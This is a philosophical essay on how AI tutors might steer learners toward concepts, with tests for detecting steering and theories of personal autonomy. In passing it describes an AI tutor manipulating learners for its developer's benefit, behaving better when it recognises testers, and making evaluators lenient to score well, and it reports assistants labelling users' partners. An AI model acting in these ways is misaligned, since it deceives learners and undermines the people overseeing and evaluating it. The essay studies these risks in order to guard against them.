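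She then has to examine the definition more carefully. The tutor's arguments may still be good, and she can assess them herself, but she can't infer that there are no serious objections because the tutor mentioned none. She has more reason to search for excluded cases, and for people the definition would disadvantage, when the tutor's developer has a lot to gain and when she has few other sources. The search is well worth spending an afternoon on for a definition of "manipulation" that exempts the tutor itself, but probably not for a definition of "isotope".

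The kind of interest matters too. The women who named sexual harassment wanted to identify and stop the treatment the concept picks out. This gave them a reason to get the concept right, because a version that missed common cases would not have served that purpose. The marketing companies gained from a definition that missed common cases. In Shields's terms, their interest interfered with inquiry.

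This suspicion can also become a way to avoid argument. A person who calls every unwelcome definition "conceptual domination" is doing what Shields says officials do with "conspiracy theory". He advises against always debating dominators as though they were sincere, because they won't change their minds and the debate may make them look respectable. But he accepts that argument can be worthwhile when the audience is undecided, as a learner with an AI tutor usually is. Ana might examine the excluded cases and conclude that the agency needs a separate category for harm that nobody intended. She could then keep the tutor's definition for her own reasons, even though this would please the tutor's developer.

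## Testing whether other teaching would have led to the same concept

Even if Ana keeps the tutor's definition for her own reasons, those reasons may come from an earlier lesson with the same tutor. To find out how much depended on the tutor, she could ask what she would think now if she had taken different lessons. Christiano and colleagues propose this kind of comparison in the appendices to their report, as part of a plan for AI to act on what people will want once they are wiser.

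### A chain of future selves

Under this plan, a person has to judge only tomorrow, not the distant future. The AI describes several versions of that person who might exist in 24 hours, depending on what it does today, and answers factual questions about them. For instance, one version has eaten dinner and another has missed a meal. The person picks the version they would most trust to decide what happens next. That version picks a successor, who picks another, and so on. The AI predicts these choices instead of waiting for people to make them, then takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

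People at the start of the chain don't need the concepts that people at the end will use, because they only have to trust the next person. Students do something similar when they choose next term's course without understanding its content.

The plan's weakness is that it relies on narrow elicitation, which misses subtle manipulation. The AI can tell Ruth whether she will be safe and fed tomorrow, but perhaps not whether someone will have talked her into a view she would reject today.

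### The paperclip advertisement

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and starts spending their time making them. The viewer can look back over those five years and find no point where their thinking went wrong. An AI that judged outcomes by the viewer's final opinion would count this as a success.

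The proposed remedy relies on such an effect being very unlikely unless somebody selects for it. Beforehand, the viewer would have been equally happy to watch a great many other advertisements, and after nearly any of those, they would have thought the paperclip project a bad idea. The AI should therefore go by what the viewer would conclude across all the futures that looked equally good in advance, and discount the one odd result. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement worked, or even know that it was manipulative.

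Christiano and colleagues call this their current best guess and expect it to need much more work. One difficulty is that the AI must estimate what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently, which may be much harder to do for other agents' choices than for its own.

### Applying the comparison to lessons

Before Ruth learns anything about gaslighting, a tester could show her outlines of a hundred lessons about couples' quarrels, including some that use stories, some that use questions, and a leaflet. The outlines leave out which concept each lesson leads to, so that Ruth can't choose by concept. She marks the lessons she would be equally happy to take. The tester then estimates what share of the marked lessons would leave her with the wide concept of gaslighting, under which any man who denies his partner's account is gaslighting her.

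Suppose 3 percent of the acceptable lessons lead to the wide concept. A tutor choosing at random would therefore pick one 3 percent of the time, while a tutor steering Ruth towards the wide concept would nearly always pick one. Ruth initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that her tutor is steering. Among 2,000 learners in her position, 100 would have steering tutors, and nearly all of those would learn the wide concept. Of the other 1,900, 57 would learn it by chance. So of the roughly 157 learners who end up with the wide concept, about 100, or 64 percent, would have had a steering tutor.

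In general, if s is the initial suspicion and f is the share of acceptable lessons that lead to the concept, the suspicion afterwards is:

s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × f)

| Share of acceptable lessons that lead to the concept | Suspicion of steering, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 3% | 64% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 6% |

If 80 percent of acceptable lessons lead to the concept, Ruth has learned almost nothing about her tutor, because she would probably have got the concept anyway.

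The calculation assumes that a tutor can steer people reliably while choosing only among options that look equally good. A contest on influencing choices, announced in *Nature Communications*, tested something similar. In the task that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* describes, a person makes 100 choices between two options, and the designer must place exactly 25 rewards on each. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ arrangements are possible. In simulations, the arrangement that best exploited a model of the chooser drew 64 percent of choices to the designer's preferred side, while an arrangement based on the wrong model drew 53 percent.

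*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning entry, which drew 69.8 percent of real people's choices to the target side. The entry rewarded that side in a regular pattern and broke the pattern whenever someone tried the other side. It also tended to place the other side's rewards where people were unlikely to look. The steering left people with fewer rewards, since those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 on average and the rest collected 24.6.

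An inspector who checked only whether both sides had equal rewards would have approved this algorithm. But choosing a button is much simpler than learning a concept, and the algorithm influenced people's choices without controlling them. If steering tutors succeeded only 70 percent of the time, Ruth's suspicion would rise to 55 percent instead of 64.

The result also depends on which lessons the tester compares. If Ruth's list included lessons about gardening, hardly any would lead to the wide concept, and the test would count against every tutor who taught it. The same thing would happen if the tester treated two concepts as different whenever they differed on a single quarrel, since almost every lesson would then lead to its own concept. The tester should decide in advance which lessons to include and what counts as the same concept, perhaps by including only lessons about quarrels and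 checking only whether Ruth calls an honest disagreement gaslighting.

Accuracy is not enough to make a lesson acceptable either. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which AI-written history summaries shifted readers' opinions, even when the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions.

### Concepts that depend on chance

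A concept can depend on the choice of teacher even if no one steered the learner. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while Harvard students tended to reject it after hearing the same arguments. The distinction is a concept for sorting sentences into those that are true because of what their words mean, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and those whose truth depends on how the world is.

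Oxford and Harvard were equally acceptable to Cohen beforehand. If they were the only two lessons on the list, half of the acceptable lessons led to the distinction, so a 5 percent suspicion of steering would rise only to about 10 percent. Vavova argues that Cohen still had reason to worry, because he had no grounds for thinking Oxford the better guide to philosophical truth and, if there is a fact of the matter, one group of students had got it wrong. He could not reassure himself by saying that the distinction was sound and that he was lucky to have gone to Oxford. The soundness of the distinction was in doubt, so he needed grounds that did not assume it.

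Ruth should follow the same rule, so she can't defend the wide concept by pointing to all the gaslighting it has helped her find. But unlike Cohen, she could keep both concepts, since they can differ without either being an error. She could use "gaslighting" for the narrow concept and another word for denials in general.

### Good teachers also choose unusual lessons

An excellent teacher may spend years finding the one lesson in thirty that works. The comparison can't distinguish this teacher from one who steers students, because both deliberately choose a rare lesson.

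Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, show how much the order of examples can matter. Participants saw "magic eggs" change the length of sticks and tried to work out the rule, which was to multiply the stick's segments by the number of stripes on the egg and then subtract the number of spots. Everyone saw the same six examples, three at a time. Of the participants who first saw the three that isolated the effect of the stripes, 37.8 percent ended up describing the rule, compared with 6 percent of those who saw the more complicated three first. Many in the second group had invented an elaborate theory before they saw the simpler examples, and half of those kept it or made it more elaborate afterward.

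A good teacher would show the simple examples first, but so would someone who wanted to plant the rule. In another version, the six examples fitted two rules equally well. One was to multiply and then subtract, and the other was to subtract and then multiply. For a stick of three segments and an egg with two stripes and one spot, the first rule gives five segments and the second gives four. Participants described the multiply-first rule 25.4 percent of the time when they saw the effect of the stripes first, and 8.7 percent of the time when they saw the effect of the spots first. Neither order was more honest, but whoever chose the order influenced which concept people learned.

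Skilled tutors change the numbers in Ruth's case. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 tutors are steering their pupils, 400 are skilled, and the other 1,500 choose blindly, with 45 of the blind choosers' pupils learning the wide concept by chance. If the wide concept is the best one available, the skilled tutors teach it too, and only 100 of the 545 learners who have it, or 18 percent, had a steering tutor. If it is a poor concept, the skilled tutors avoid it, and the figure is 100 out of 145, or 69 percent. So Ruth cannot interpret the rarity of her lesson until she knows whether the concept is good, which is what she was hoping to find out.

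Christiano and colleagues can tolerate this problem better than Ruth can. They want to protect people from an attacker whose methods nobody understands, which may justify discarding some good influences along with the bad. But a learner who discarded every concept she owed to an unusually good teacher would lose many of her best ones.

A better question is whether the same tutor would have led Ruth to reject the concept if it had been a bad one. A skilled tutor would have, but a tutor that was steering her would have taught it anyway. Nobody can rerun her lesson with the concept's merits changed, but testers can see how the tutor handles other concepts by posing as learners who already have faulty ones. One might say that forgetting the groceries is gaslighting, and another that a company can't be a pyramid scheme as long as its own distributors buy the products. A skilled tutor should bring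 up cases that expose the fault.

Some of the faulty concepts should suit the developer, such as a definition of manipulation that no chatbot could meet. A tutor that corrects the mistake about groceries but not this one is skilled at correcting concepts but biased in the developer's favor.

The method works only where testers already know which concepts are faulty. For a concept that only a machine has, they would have to rely on the tutor's record with familiar concepts. A tutor that recognised the testers might also behave better with them than with other learners.

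### When sound thinking needs unusual conditions

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to their own proposal. People are adapted to breathing a certain mixture of gases at a certain pressure. If slightly different air gradually deranged them, too slowly for an onlooker to notice, an AI comparing many possible atmospheres would find that people go mad in most of them. It would then treat madness as the normal result of careful thought and sanity as an exception to be suspicious of.

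Education works the same way. Someone raised among people who believed in miasma would probably find lessons about bad air more acceptable than lessons about invisible creatures, and nearly all the lessons they accepted would confirm what they already thought. The theory that germs cause disease would look like the paperclip advertisement. Likewise, if Ruth grew up in a family that never trusted her memory, most of the lessons she would find acceptable might teach her to doubt it further, and the few that taught her the narrow concept of gaslighting could be the sound ones.

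In reply, Christiano and colleagues keep a presumption in favour of what happens in most situations, but let arguments override it. The best argument would be that a situation closely resembles the past conditions in which people lived and reasoned. They don't favour the default outcome, since manipulators may already be influencing it.

For lessons, this suggests giving more weight to conditions in which people have often corrected their mistakes, such as having plenty of time, hearing from people who disagree, and being able to check things for themselves. This is sensible, but people have little history of learning from AI tutors, so it will tend to count against them, even when they teach a good concept that no person could teach.

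### Agreement between tutors

Ruth might ask five chatbots about gaslighting and find that they all teach the wide concept. If each independently had a 20 percent chance of making this mistake, all five would make it only about one time in 3,000. But if they learned the mistake from the same articles and forum posts, the chance that all five make it would be close to 20 percent. Developers also sometimes train one model on another's output, which makes agreement even less informative.

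A shared slant can therefore make the comparison falsely reassuring. If most of the acceptable lessons come from similar chatbots, 80 percent of them might lead to the wide concept, and Ruth's suspicion would hardly change. The same happens if several developers gain from the same concept and each steers towards it. Vavova similarly argues that if a dictator has brainwashed everyone, the lack of disagreement with the dictator gives no assurance that anyone's beliefs are reliable.

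Ruth would get better evidence from sources that could have gone wrong in different ways, such as a therapist who trained before chatbots existed, a leaflet from a women's refuge, and the 1938 play. Another model would also help if it was trained on different text, but coming from a different company would not be enough.

### How small errors accumulate

Even without a manipulator, each person in the chain of future selves might choose badly. If each step carries a 1 percent chance of a bad choice that nobody notices, the chance of completing 100 steps (a little over three months at one step a day) without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 90 percent of chains to complete 100 steps without one, the error rate would have to be about one in a thousand.

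A series of lessons can go wrong when each one makes the next seem acceptable. Ruth learns that any denial is gaslighting, so she finds it reasonable to take a lesson on why gaslighters never change, and then one on why friends who defend a gaslighter are enabling him. She would have refused the third lesson when she first opened the chatbot.

Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors may make the process go badly wrong, but reply that ordinary life carries the same risk. People already decide each day what sort of person to be tomorrow, and then rely on that person to decide well. They compare this to a bucket brigade, in which people pass buckets of water from hand to hand. In their view, the AI only helps bring about the tomorrow that each person wants, and people can be as cautious about changing themselves as before.

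This is a good reply to anyone who demands a guarantee, since there is none without AI either, but it holds only if AI does not raise the error rate. With an error rate of half a percent per step, 61 percent of chains would get through 100 steps without an error. At 2 percent, only 13 percent would. An AI that searches through many possible future selves might well raise the rate, because the one that looks best may look best for a bad reason. Christiano and colleagues note this danger and suggest that it may sometimes be better to delegate to a range of possible people than to the one that looks best.

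The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the chance of recovering from a wrong turn. If each later self had a 5 percent chance of noticing and correcting the problem, about 83 percent of chains would be on course at any given time in the long run. Being able to revise a concept therefore matters more than never learning a bad one. But a bad concept can damage that ability. Once Ruth believes that friends who defend her boyfriend are enabling him, she is less likely to listen to the people who could correct her. In ordinary life, people tend to make different mistakes, so a friend can often see what Ruth has missed. If her friends all use the same tutor, they may miss it too.

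### Who should do the judging

It may be much easier for an AI to get good marks from future people by making them more lenient than by serving them well. To remove this incentive, Christiano and colleagues want to separate the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it. Someone in one possible future would judge a different future, using the AI's answers to factual questions about it. Making the people in a future easier to satisfy would then not improve that future's score.

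For the same reason, a developer shouldn't evaluate Ruth's lesson by asking her afterwards whether she is glad she took it. If the lesson taught her to see gaslighting everywhere, she will probably say yes. Someone who learned about gaslighting elsewhere could instead read her account of several quarrels, look at the old messages, and judge whether she now understands her relationship better.

But the outsider may not understand what they are judging. Before the concept of sexual harassment existed, a sensible person shown a future in which women reported their employers for "flirting" might have concluded that something had gone badly wrong. A baffled outsider may be tempted to ask the people living in that future whether things are going well, and the outsider's judgment would then no longer be independent of theirs. The evaluator should therefore have learned the concept, but by a different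 route from the person being judged. Several evaluators who took different routes would be better than one, because each will have their own blind spots.

### What researchers can try now

Researchers can randomly assign similar people to different lessons and compare the groups, though nobody can observe what Ruth herself would have learned from a different lesson.

Schools already allow experiments of roughly this kind. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools, in which all the students had the same AI tutor but researchers randomly varied the order of their practice problems. The Hechinger Report says close to 800 students took part. Half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard, and the other half got a personalised one. A test of concepts could use the same design and end by having students from both groups sort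 new cases.

Researchers have randomised the tutor as well as the lesson. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people write essays with no AI, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both. The ideas of people who had one assistant were slightly more alike than those of people who wrote alone, but the ideas of people who had both were not. The paired assistants also had different jobs, such as raising counterarguments and checking evidence, so the jobs, rather than the use of two models, may explain the difference. People also had help while writing the essays, and they might think differently without it. In a separate maths experiment, Kumar and colleagues took the help away before testing people. A study of concepts would need both different tutors and an unaided test.

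Researchers could simulate lessons that would be too slow or harmful to try on people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) does this for the systems that choose what people see online. It trains a model on records of past behaviour to predict "natural preference shifts", which are how users' preferences would change if the system chose items at random. It then penalises a recommender for shifting preferences away from this baseline. With simulated users, the predictions came close to the actual changes, and the penalty kept preferences closer to the baseline. A tutor trained this way would be less able to steer students, but the penalty would also discourage good teaching, since random lessons are seldom the best.

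The trial comparing a chatbot with a leaflet could add a counsellor and a second, unrelated chatbot, and include only people who had agreed beforehand that any of the four would be fine. If three of the first 100 people later called honest disagreements gaslighting, the best estimate would be 3 percent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. Ruth could then reasonably put her suspicion of a tutor that had taught her the wide concept anywhere from 38 to 89 percent. A trial meant to justify an accusation would therefore need many more people.

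## Deciding whether the learner endorses the concept on reflection

Suppose Ruth decides there is a 50 percent chance that her chatbot steered her towards the wide concept of gaslighting. She still has to decide whether to keep using the concept. It could be useful by accident even if the chatbot was steering her, and she might reject it on reflection even if the chatbot was honest. So it seems natural to let her think it over and go by what she concludes.

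The learner's conclusion about whether she endorses the concept may itself be an effect of the lesson. Philosophers have worked on this problem for more than fifty years in work on personal autonomy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the capacity to decide for oneself and pursue a course of action in one's life. Most of them wrote about desires and values, so their answers need some adjustment to fit concepts.

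### What makes a desire someone's own

Harry Frankfurt's answer relies on people's attitudes towards their own desires. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) retells Frankfurt's example of a drug addict who approves of his craving, though he will take the drug whatever he thinks about it. Another addict has an equally strong craving but opposes it. On Frankfurt's view, the first addict has made the desire his own by identifying with it, while the second addict's desire may overpower her like an outside force.

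Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if they identify with it, however they came to do so. In a passage that Mele (2025) quotes in *Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits well with the rest of their psychology, "it really does not matter how he got that way". But a skilled manipulator could plant the approval along with the desire. The view also leads to a regress. If a craving becomes mine because I approve of it, someone can ask what makes the approval mine, and then ask the same about my answer.

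Talbert defends Frankfurt on the narrower question of whether a manipulated person deserves blame. He considers a woman whom manipulators have turned into a psychological copy of Charles Manson. If she then injures someone out of malice, Talbert argues, the malice is real and others can reasonably blame her for it. He may be right, but a person can deserve blame for acting on a concept that isn't her own. If Ruth humiliates her boyfriend in front of his family because she takes him for a gaslighter, he can fairly blame her even though she may still wonder whether the concept is hers.

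Gerald Dworkin, whose view was close to Frankfurt's, added a requirement that he called procedural independence. People must identify with their desires, and that identification must not result from anything that subverts their critical faculties, such as hypnosis or manipulation. Dworkin put no limit on what people could independently choose, so they might even choose to obey someone else's orders. The requirement's weak point is that it depends on distinguishing influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), this is very hard to do without relying on the idea of autonomy that the distinction is meant to explain. Ruth's twelve stories made her better at noticing denials and worse at noticing honest disagreement. Nobody can say whether that improved her powers of reflection without first deciding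 what she ought to notice.

John Christman shifted attention from the desire to the way it developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his original conditions:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
- Factors that inhibit self-reflection do not account for this lack of resistance.
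- The reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In later work, Christman asked whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after considering how it arose. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Politics of Persons* defines this alienation as feeling constrained by a trait and firmly wanting to reject it. In *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, Killmister compares Christman's question with Frankfurt's, using the example of someone who wants a slice of cheesecake. Frankfurt would ask whether they want to want it, and Christman would ask how they would feel about wanting it if they learned that a hypnotist had planted the desire.

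Killmister's example of a woman called Meredith poses a problem for Christman. Meredith's much older partner tells her that he would find her more attractive with larger breasts, and after some reflection she decides to have surgery. If she learned that her ideal of beauty came from patriarchal norms, she might feel alienated from her decision. But if she has absorbed those norms thoroughly, she may also approve of the upbringing that gave them to her.

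Killmister thinks critics overstate this problem. A woman who has absorbed one set of norms still has other beliefs and values, and can use them to criticise the norms. If she still accepts the norms after doing so, they have plausibly become her own. Only someone whose every belief came from indoctrination would have nothing to criticise with, and anyone who insists that such a person has a truer self underneath is assuming a self that existed before any social influence. Killmister still thinks Christman's conditions are too weak to settle whether Meredith is autonomous.

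Alfred Mele would examine the history itself, not only how the person feels about it. In his best-known case, which Killmister also retells, Ann is a philosopher who gladly devotes her life to her work, while her colleague Beth prefers to keep time for other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth and has manipulators secretly alter her brain to give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann, with the same enthusiasm. A test of only their present states of mind would give both women the same result, yet Beth seems to have lost her autonomy. Asking Beth how she feels about the manipulation might not help, because she would judge it by Ann's values and might well be grateful.

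Mele's solution is that a value isn't autonomous if the person acquired it through a process that bypassed their control over their own mental life and they now practically can't shed it. He makes exceptions for people who arranged the bypassing themselves, and for people whose other values, acquired without such bypassing, would support the new one. Killmister replies that many values from an ordinary upbringing would then fail the test. Parents instil respect for evidence in children who are too young to assess it, and few adults could get rid of it if they tried. Endorsing it later wouldn't qualify them for an exception, since they would have to rely on respect for evidence to do so. Children acquire concepts like "because" and "fair" in much the same way.

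### What changes when the question is about a concept

Someone can feel a craving for a cigarette and disapprove of it, but Ruth doesn't feel the concept of gaslighting in this way. She just sees her boyfriend as a gaslighter, and may have strong opinions about him but none about the concept. So the higher-order attitude that Frankfurt looks for may not exist until somebody asks her what she thinks of the concept. Christman's test has a similar problem, since people seldom feel constrained by the categories they think in.

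It is also less obvious what endorsing a concept would involve. Queloz offers a useful answer in terms of "reasons for reasons", meaning reasons to treat the facts a concept picks out as reasons at all. Ruth endorses the wide concept on reflection if she thinks she has good reason to count any denial by a partner against him. She could be certain that her boyfriend is a gaslighter without ever having considered whether she has such a reason.

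Dropping a concept also differs from losing a desire. A former smoker may stop wanting cigarettes, but Ruth will not stop understanding what gaslighting means. *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* (Queloz 2022) distinguishes engaged from disengaged use of a concept. A historian of religion uses the concept of blasphemy in a disengaged way if she can work out which remarks a medieval bishop would have called blasphemous but never treats blasphemy as a reason to do anything. The bishop did treat it as a reason to act, so his use was engaged. Dropping a concept, in the sense that matters for ownership, means giving up engaged use of it.

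Even this may be too strict. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly declared that he could do no other than stand by his views. His inability to abandon them doesn't show that they weren't his. Weimer imagines that on the night before his hearing, Luther gets reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages his views rested on. If Luther couldn't take in this evidence or act on it, people would begin to doubt that he was in control of his views. The third condition of ownership, that the learner can still revise or drop the concept, needs the same qualification. Ruth has to be able to drop the concept of gaslighting if she gets good reason to, but she doesn't have to be able to do so at will.

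A test for planted values can also miss a planted concept. In his recent work on moral responsibility, Mele concentrates on cases in which manipulators suddenly and radically change a person's values. He contrasts these with the case of Phil, a kind man who has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly implant the opposite view overnight. The next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does, but this time thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects few readers to feel inclined to deny that Phil is responsible for his good deed.

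The surgeons changed how Phil classifies people but not what he cares about, which seems fairly harmless. Ruth also cares about honesty and affection as much as she did before her lesson. But the concept of gaslighting affects which of her boyfriend's remarks she counts as dishonest, so a tutor could preserve all her values and still change most of what she does because of them.

### When the learner judges the concept by using it

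Weimer explains why an intact ability to reflect is not enough. A manipulator could leave that ability undamaged and make the planted values so central to the victim's identity that she starts from them whenever she evaluates herself. She would then ask whether her friendships and habits live up to those values, but hardly ever whether she should hold them.

Suppose Ruth considers whether the wide concept of gaslighting is a good one. She thinks back over her quarrels, finds forty occasions on which her boyfriend denied what she said, and concludes that the concept has explained a great deal. She has been sincere and careful, and her memories may all be accurate. But she counted the denials as successes for the concept because they qualify as gaslighting under that concept, and a woman with the narrow concept could review the same forty occasions and count only six as gaslighting.

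Some concepts make reflection more circular because they also apply to doubts about whether they fit. Victims of gaslighting learn to distrust their own judgment, so when Ruth begins to doubt that her boyfriend is gaslighting her, she can take the doubt as a sign that he is. "In denial" and "brainwashed" work similarly. Nobody should ban such concepts, since people's doubts sometimes are symptoms of gaslighting, denial or brainwashing. But a learner who has one of these concepts should put less trust in the feeling that everything fits.

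*Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation*, a 2026 conference abstract, warns that trouble can begin the moment the learner accepts the AI's wording.

According to *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation*, people who talk things through with a language model may accept its phrasing too soon as a true expression of what they think. Suppose Ruth types two rambling paragraphs about her boyfriend, and the chatbot replies that he makes her feel small so that he can feel big. She thinks this is exactly what she meant.

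The chatbot's sentence may describe what Ruth felt, but her unease was vague, and other sentences might have fitted it equally well, for example that he is frightened of being wrong, or that the two of them have stopped liking each other. Once she has accepted the chatbot's sentence, she may remember having thought it all along, and when she later reflects on the relationship, she will find it among her own ideas. The abstract lists abilities that bear on whether a belief is one's own, including telling different thoughts apart and putting them into words. Ruth could use both by writing two or three rival sentences before settling on one.

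### When only the later self can see the reasons

If Ruth's present self is biased, asking what she would have said before the lesson may not work either, for a reason given in L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that life as a vampire is wonderful and that no human could understand it. Their enthusiasm settles little, since becoming vampires may have produced it. Paul argues that the person can't work out how much they would value the new life, because the experience would both teach them something they can't learn any other way and change what they care about. She thinks the decision to have a first child is similar.

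Few concepts transform people this much. Ruth could have read a definition of gaslighting in advance and understood most of it. But when a concept both describes and evaluates, a person may see its point only after using it for a while. If they reject it before then, that may show only that they haven't yet seen the point.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes how the earlier self can still take part. Her example is a student in a music appreciation class who doesn't yet enjoy classical music but would like to. The student can't give the reasons a music lover would give for listening, and she may have to bribe herself to sit through a symphony. But she believes there is something in the music that she is failing to hear, and she knows that her present reasons for listening are not the best ones. Callard calls such reasons proleptic because they anticipate reasons the person hopes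 to understand later.

If Ruth went to the chatbot because she sensed that she was missing something about her quarrels, her position was like the student's, and what she learned was partly her own doing. Her position was different if she asked for help with a birthday message and the chatbot brought up gaslighting. The distinction is useful, but it concerns how the learner took part and doesn't rule out bad concepts, since a recruit to a cult may also sense that he is missing something and work hard to find it.

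### Looking for a standard outside both selves

Many philosophers would advise Ruth to use reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman described for logic and John Rawls named and applied to ethics. A person moves back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising either until they fit together. In the "wide" version, the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

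Ruth's principle might be that anyone who denies a partner's or relative's account of events is gaslighting them. She then remembers sincerely denying her sister's claim that she had promised to host Christmas. The principle implies that she was gaslighting her sister, but she doesn't believe she was. She has to give up either that belief or the principle.

The method works here because Ruth had a firm view about Christmas that the chatbot hadn't influenced. Killmister relies on the same kind of independence when she says that Meredith could criticise one set of norms from the standpoint of her other values. But if Ruth had spent a year reclassifying her whole family with the chatbot's help, she might accept that she had gaslighted her sister, and her principle and her judgments would then agree. Reflective equilibrium also doesn't give her a standard outside both selves, because her present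 self carries it out.

Queloz's idea that concepts meet needs comes closer. These needs depend on what people care about, what they can do unaided, and the situation they are in. Ruth cares about whether she can trust her memory. She can't replay the quarrels, and she lives with a man who may sometimes lie about them, so she needs to separate lies that undermine her memory from honest disagreements. The narrow concept lets her do this, while the wide concept covers both. An outsider could check this without asking how Ruth feels about the concept now or whether she would have seen its point before. She doesn't need a perfectly sharp definition either, because Queloz argues that a vague concept is sometimes what people need.

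To find out what she needs, Ruth has to examine the concept without already accepting it. Queloz recommends using a concept in a disengaged way to decide whether to use it in an engaged way. Ruth could list what the wide concept counts as gaslighting and what it implies about each case, as if describing another country's customs, without yet treating any of it as a reason to leave. This partly answers the circularity problem, because she still has to understand the concept but no longer has to assume that it is a good one.

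The answer is only partial because lessons can change what people care about, and so what they need. Ruth can still judge by the many concerns she had before the lesson and has kept. Paul's vampire may share very few concerns with the human they used to be, and in that case there may be no standard outside both selves.

### What users approve of and what they regret

Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations gives some idea of how far to trust people's approval at the time. They define people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are untrue to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. They use "values" to mean deep guiding principles rather than passing preferences.

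They explain inauthentic value judgments with the example of someone who must decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. This person knows the facts and sees that the forest matters, but a conversation with an AI pressures them, without their noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. The judgment is inauthentic even though they have every fact right, and it would be just as inauthentic if the AI had pushed them toward protecting the forest.

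This definition measures people's judgments against values they already have, so it fits Frankfurt's picture better than Callard's. Someone outgrowing an old value for good reasons might look, for a while, like someone whose judgment an AI had distorted. Sharma and colleagues say that people must discover their values for themselves, which allows for growth, but a transcript would seldom show whether a change was growth or distortion.

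The researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, partly because transcripts seldom reveal people's real values. They had another copy of Claude grade conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, about 1 conversation in 2,100 showed severe potential for distorted value judgments, meaning that the user systematically outsourced moral judgment to the assistant. About 1 in 70 showed mild potential, meaning that the user occasionally asked for the assistant's opinion on values. Roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion.

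The severe cases include conversations in which the assistant labelled users' partners, and these resemble Ruth's lessons. Over 15 to more than 200 exchanges, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them, and they consistently accepted the assistant's descriptions, such as "gaslighting". Anthropic stresses that these users were not passive victims, because they asked for verdicts and Claude supplied them. The users did start it, but a person who asks for a verdict on a partner hasn't asked for a new way of classifying partners, and may not notice that the assistant has given them one.

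The finding that users gave above-average approval to exchanges with potential for distortion comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations. Where there were signs of actual distortion, approval fell well below average if users seemed to have made judgments or taken actions against their own values, but stayed above average if they had adopted false beliefs. The drop is less informative than it looks, because the researchers identified those cases partly by users' expressions of regret. The continued approval from users with false beliefs is more worrying. Most users in the main sample who had acted on such beliefs expressed no regret and continued to hold them.

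The clearest regret in the study was over messages the assistant had drafted or coached. About 1 conversation in 5,600 showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, typically by sending such a message to a partner, former partner or relative. Some then wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Yet people who let the assistant script their messages tended to greet the drafts with replies such as "perfect". So wording can seem right to someone reading a draft but seem like another person's once they have sent it. Although these cases involve messages rather than concepts, they are the closest the study comes to the early adoption of an AI's phrasing.

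In the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no case in which a user's value judgment had demonstrably become distorted. They warn against reading this as good news, because they could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. Someone who realises a year later that her husband was never a narcissist is unlikely to go back and tell the chatbot. The study looked at single transcripts from one company's assistant and did not follow users over time.

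The grading was fairly rough too. Over 95 percent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as close enough. A conversation can also have potential for distortion without causing harm. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether her partner is abusive, gets a firm yes and leaves him may have been right to leave.

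### A test in three parts

The learner's judgment before or after the lesson is not enough on its own to show that they endorse the concept, and their approval during the lesson is weak evidence. A more demanding test would combine evidence from before the lesson, after it, and some time later.

**The earlier self would accept the process if told of it.** The description should cover how the tutor picks its examples, what its training rewarded and who stands to gain. It need not make the concept's value clear in advance, so Paul's problem is less serious here. A music student can agree to a course before they can hear what is in the music. Mele's Beth would fail this condition because she would have refused the dean's procedure. It is best to ask learners beforehand, since someone who has come to love a concept may misjudge what they would once have accepted. The condition can still give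 the wrong result when people start from bad beliefs, as with those who believed in miasma and would have refused lessons about germs.

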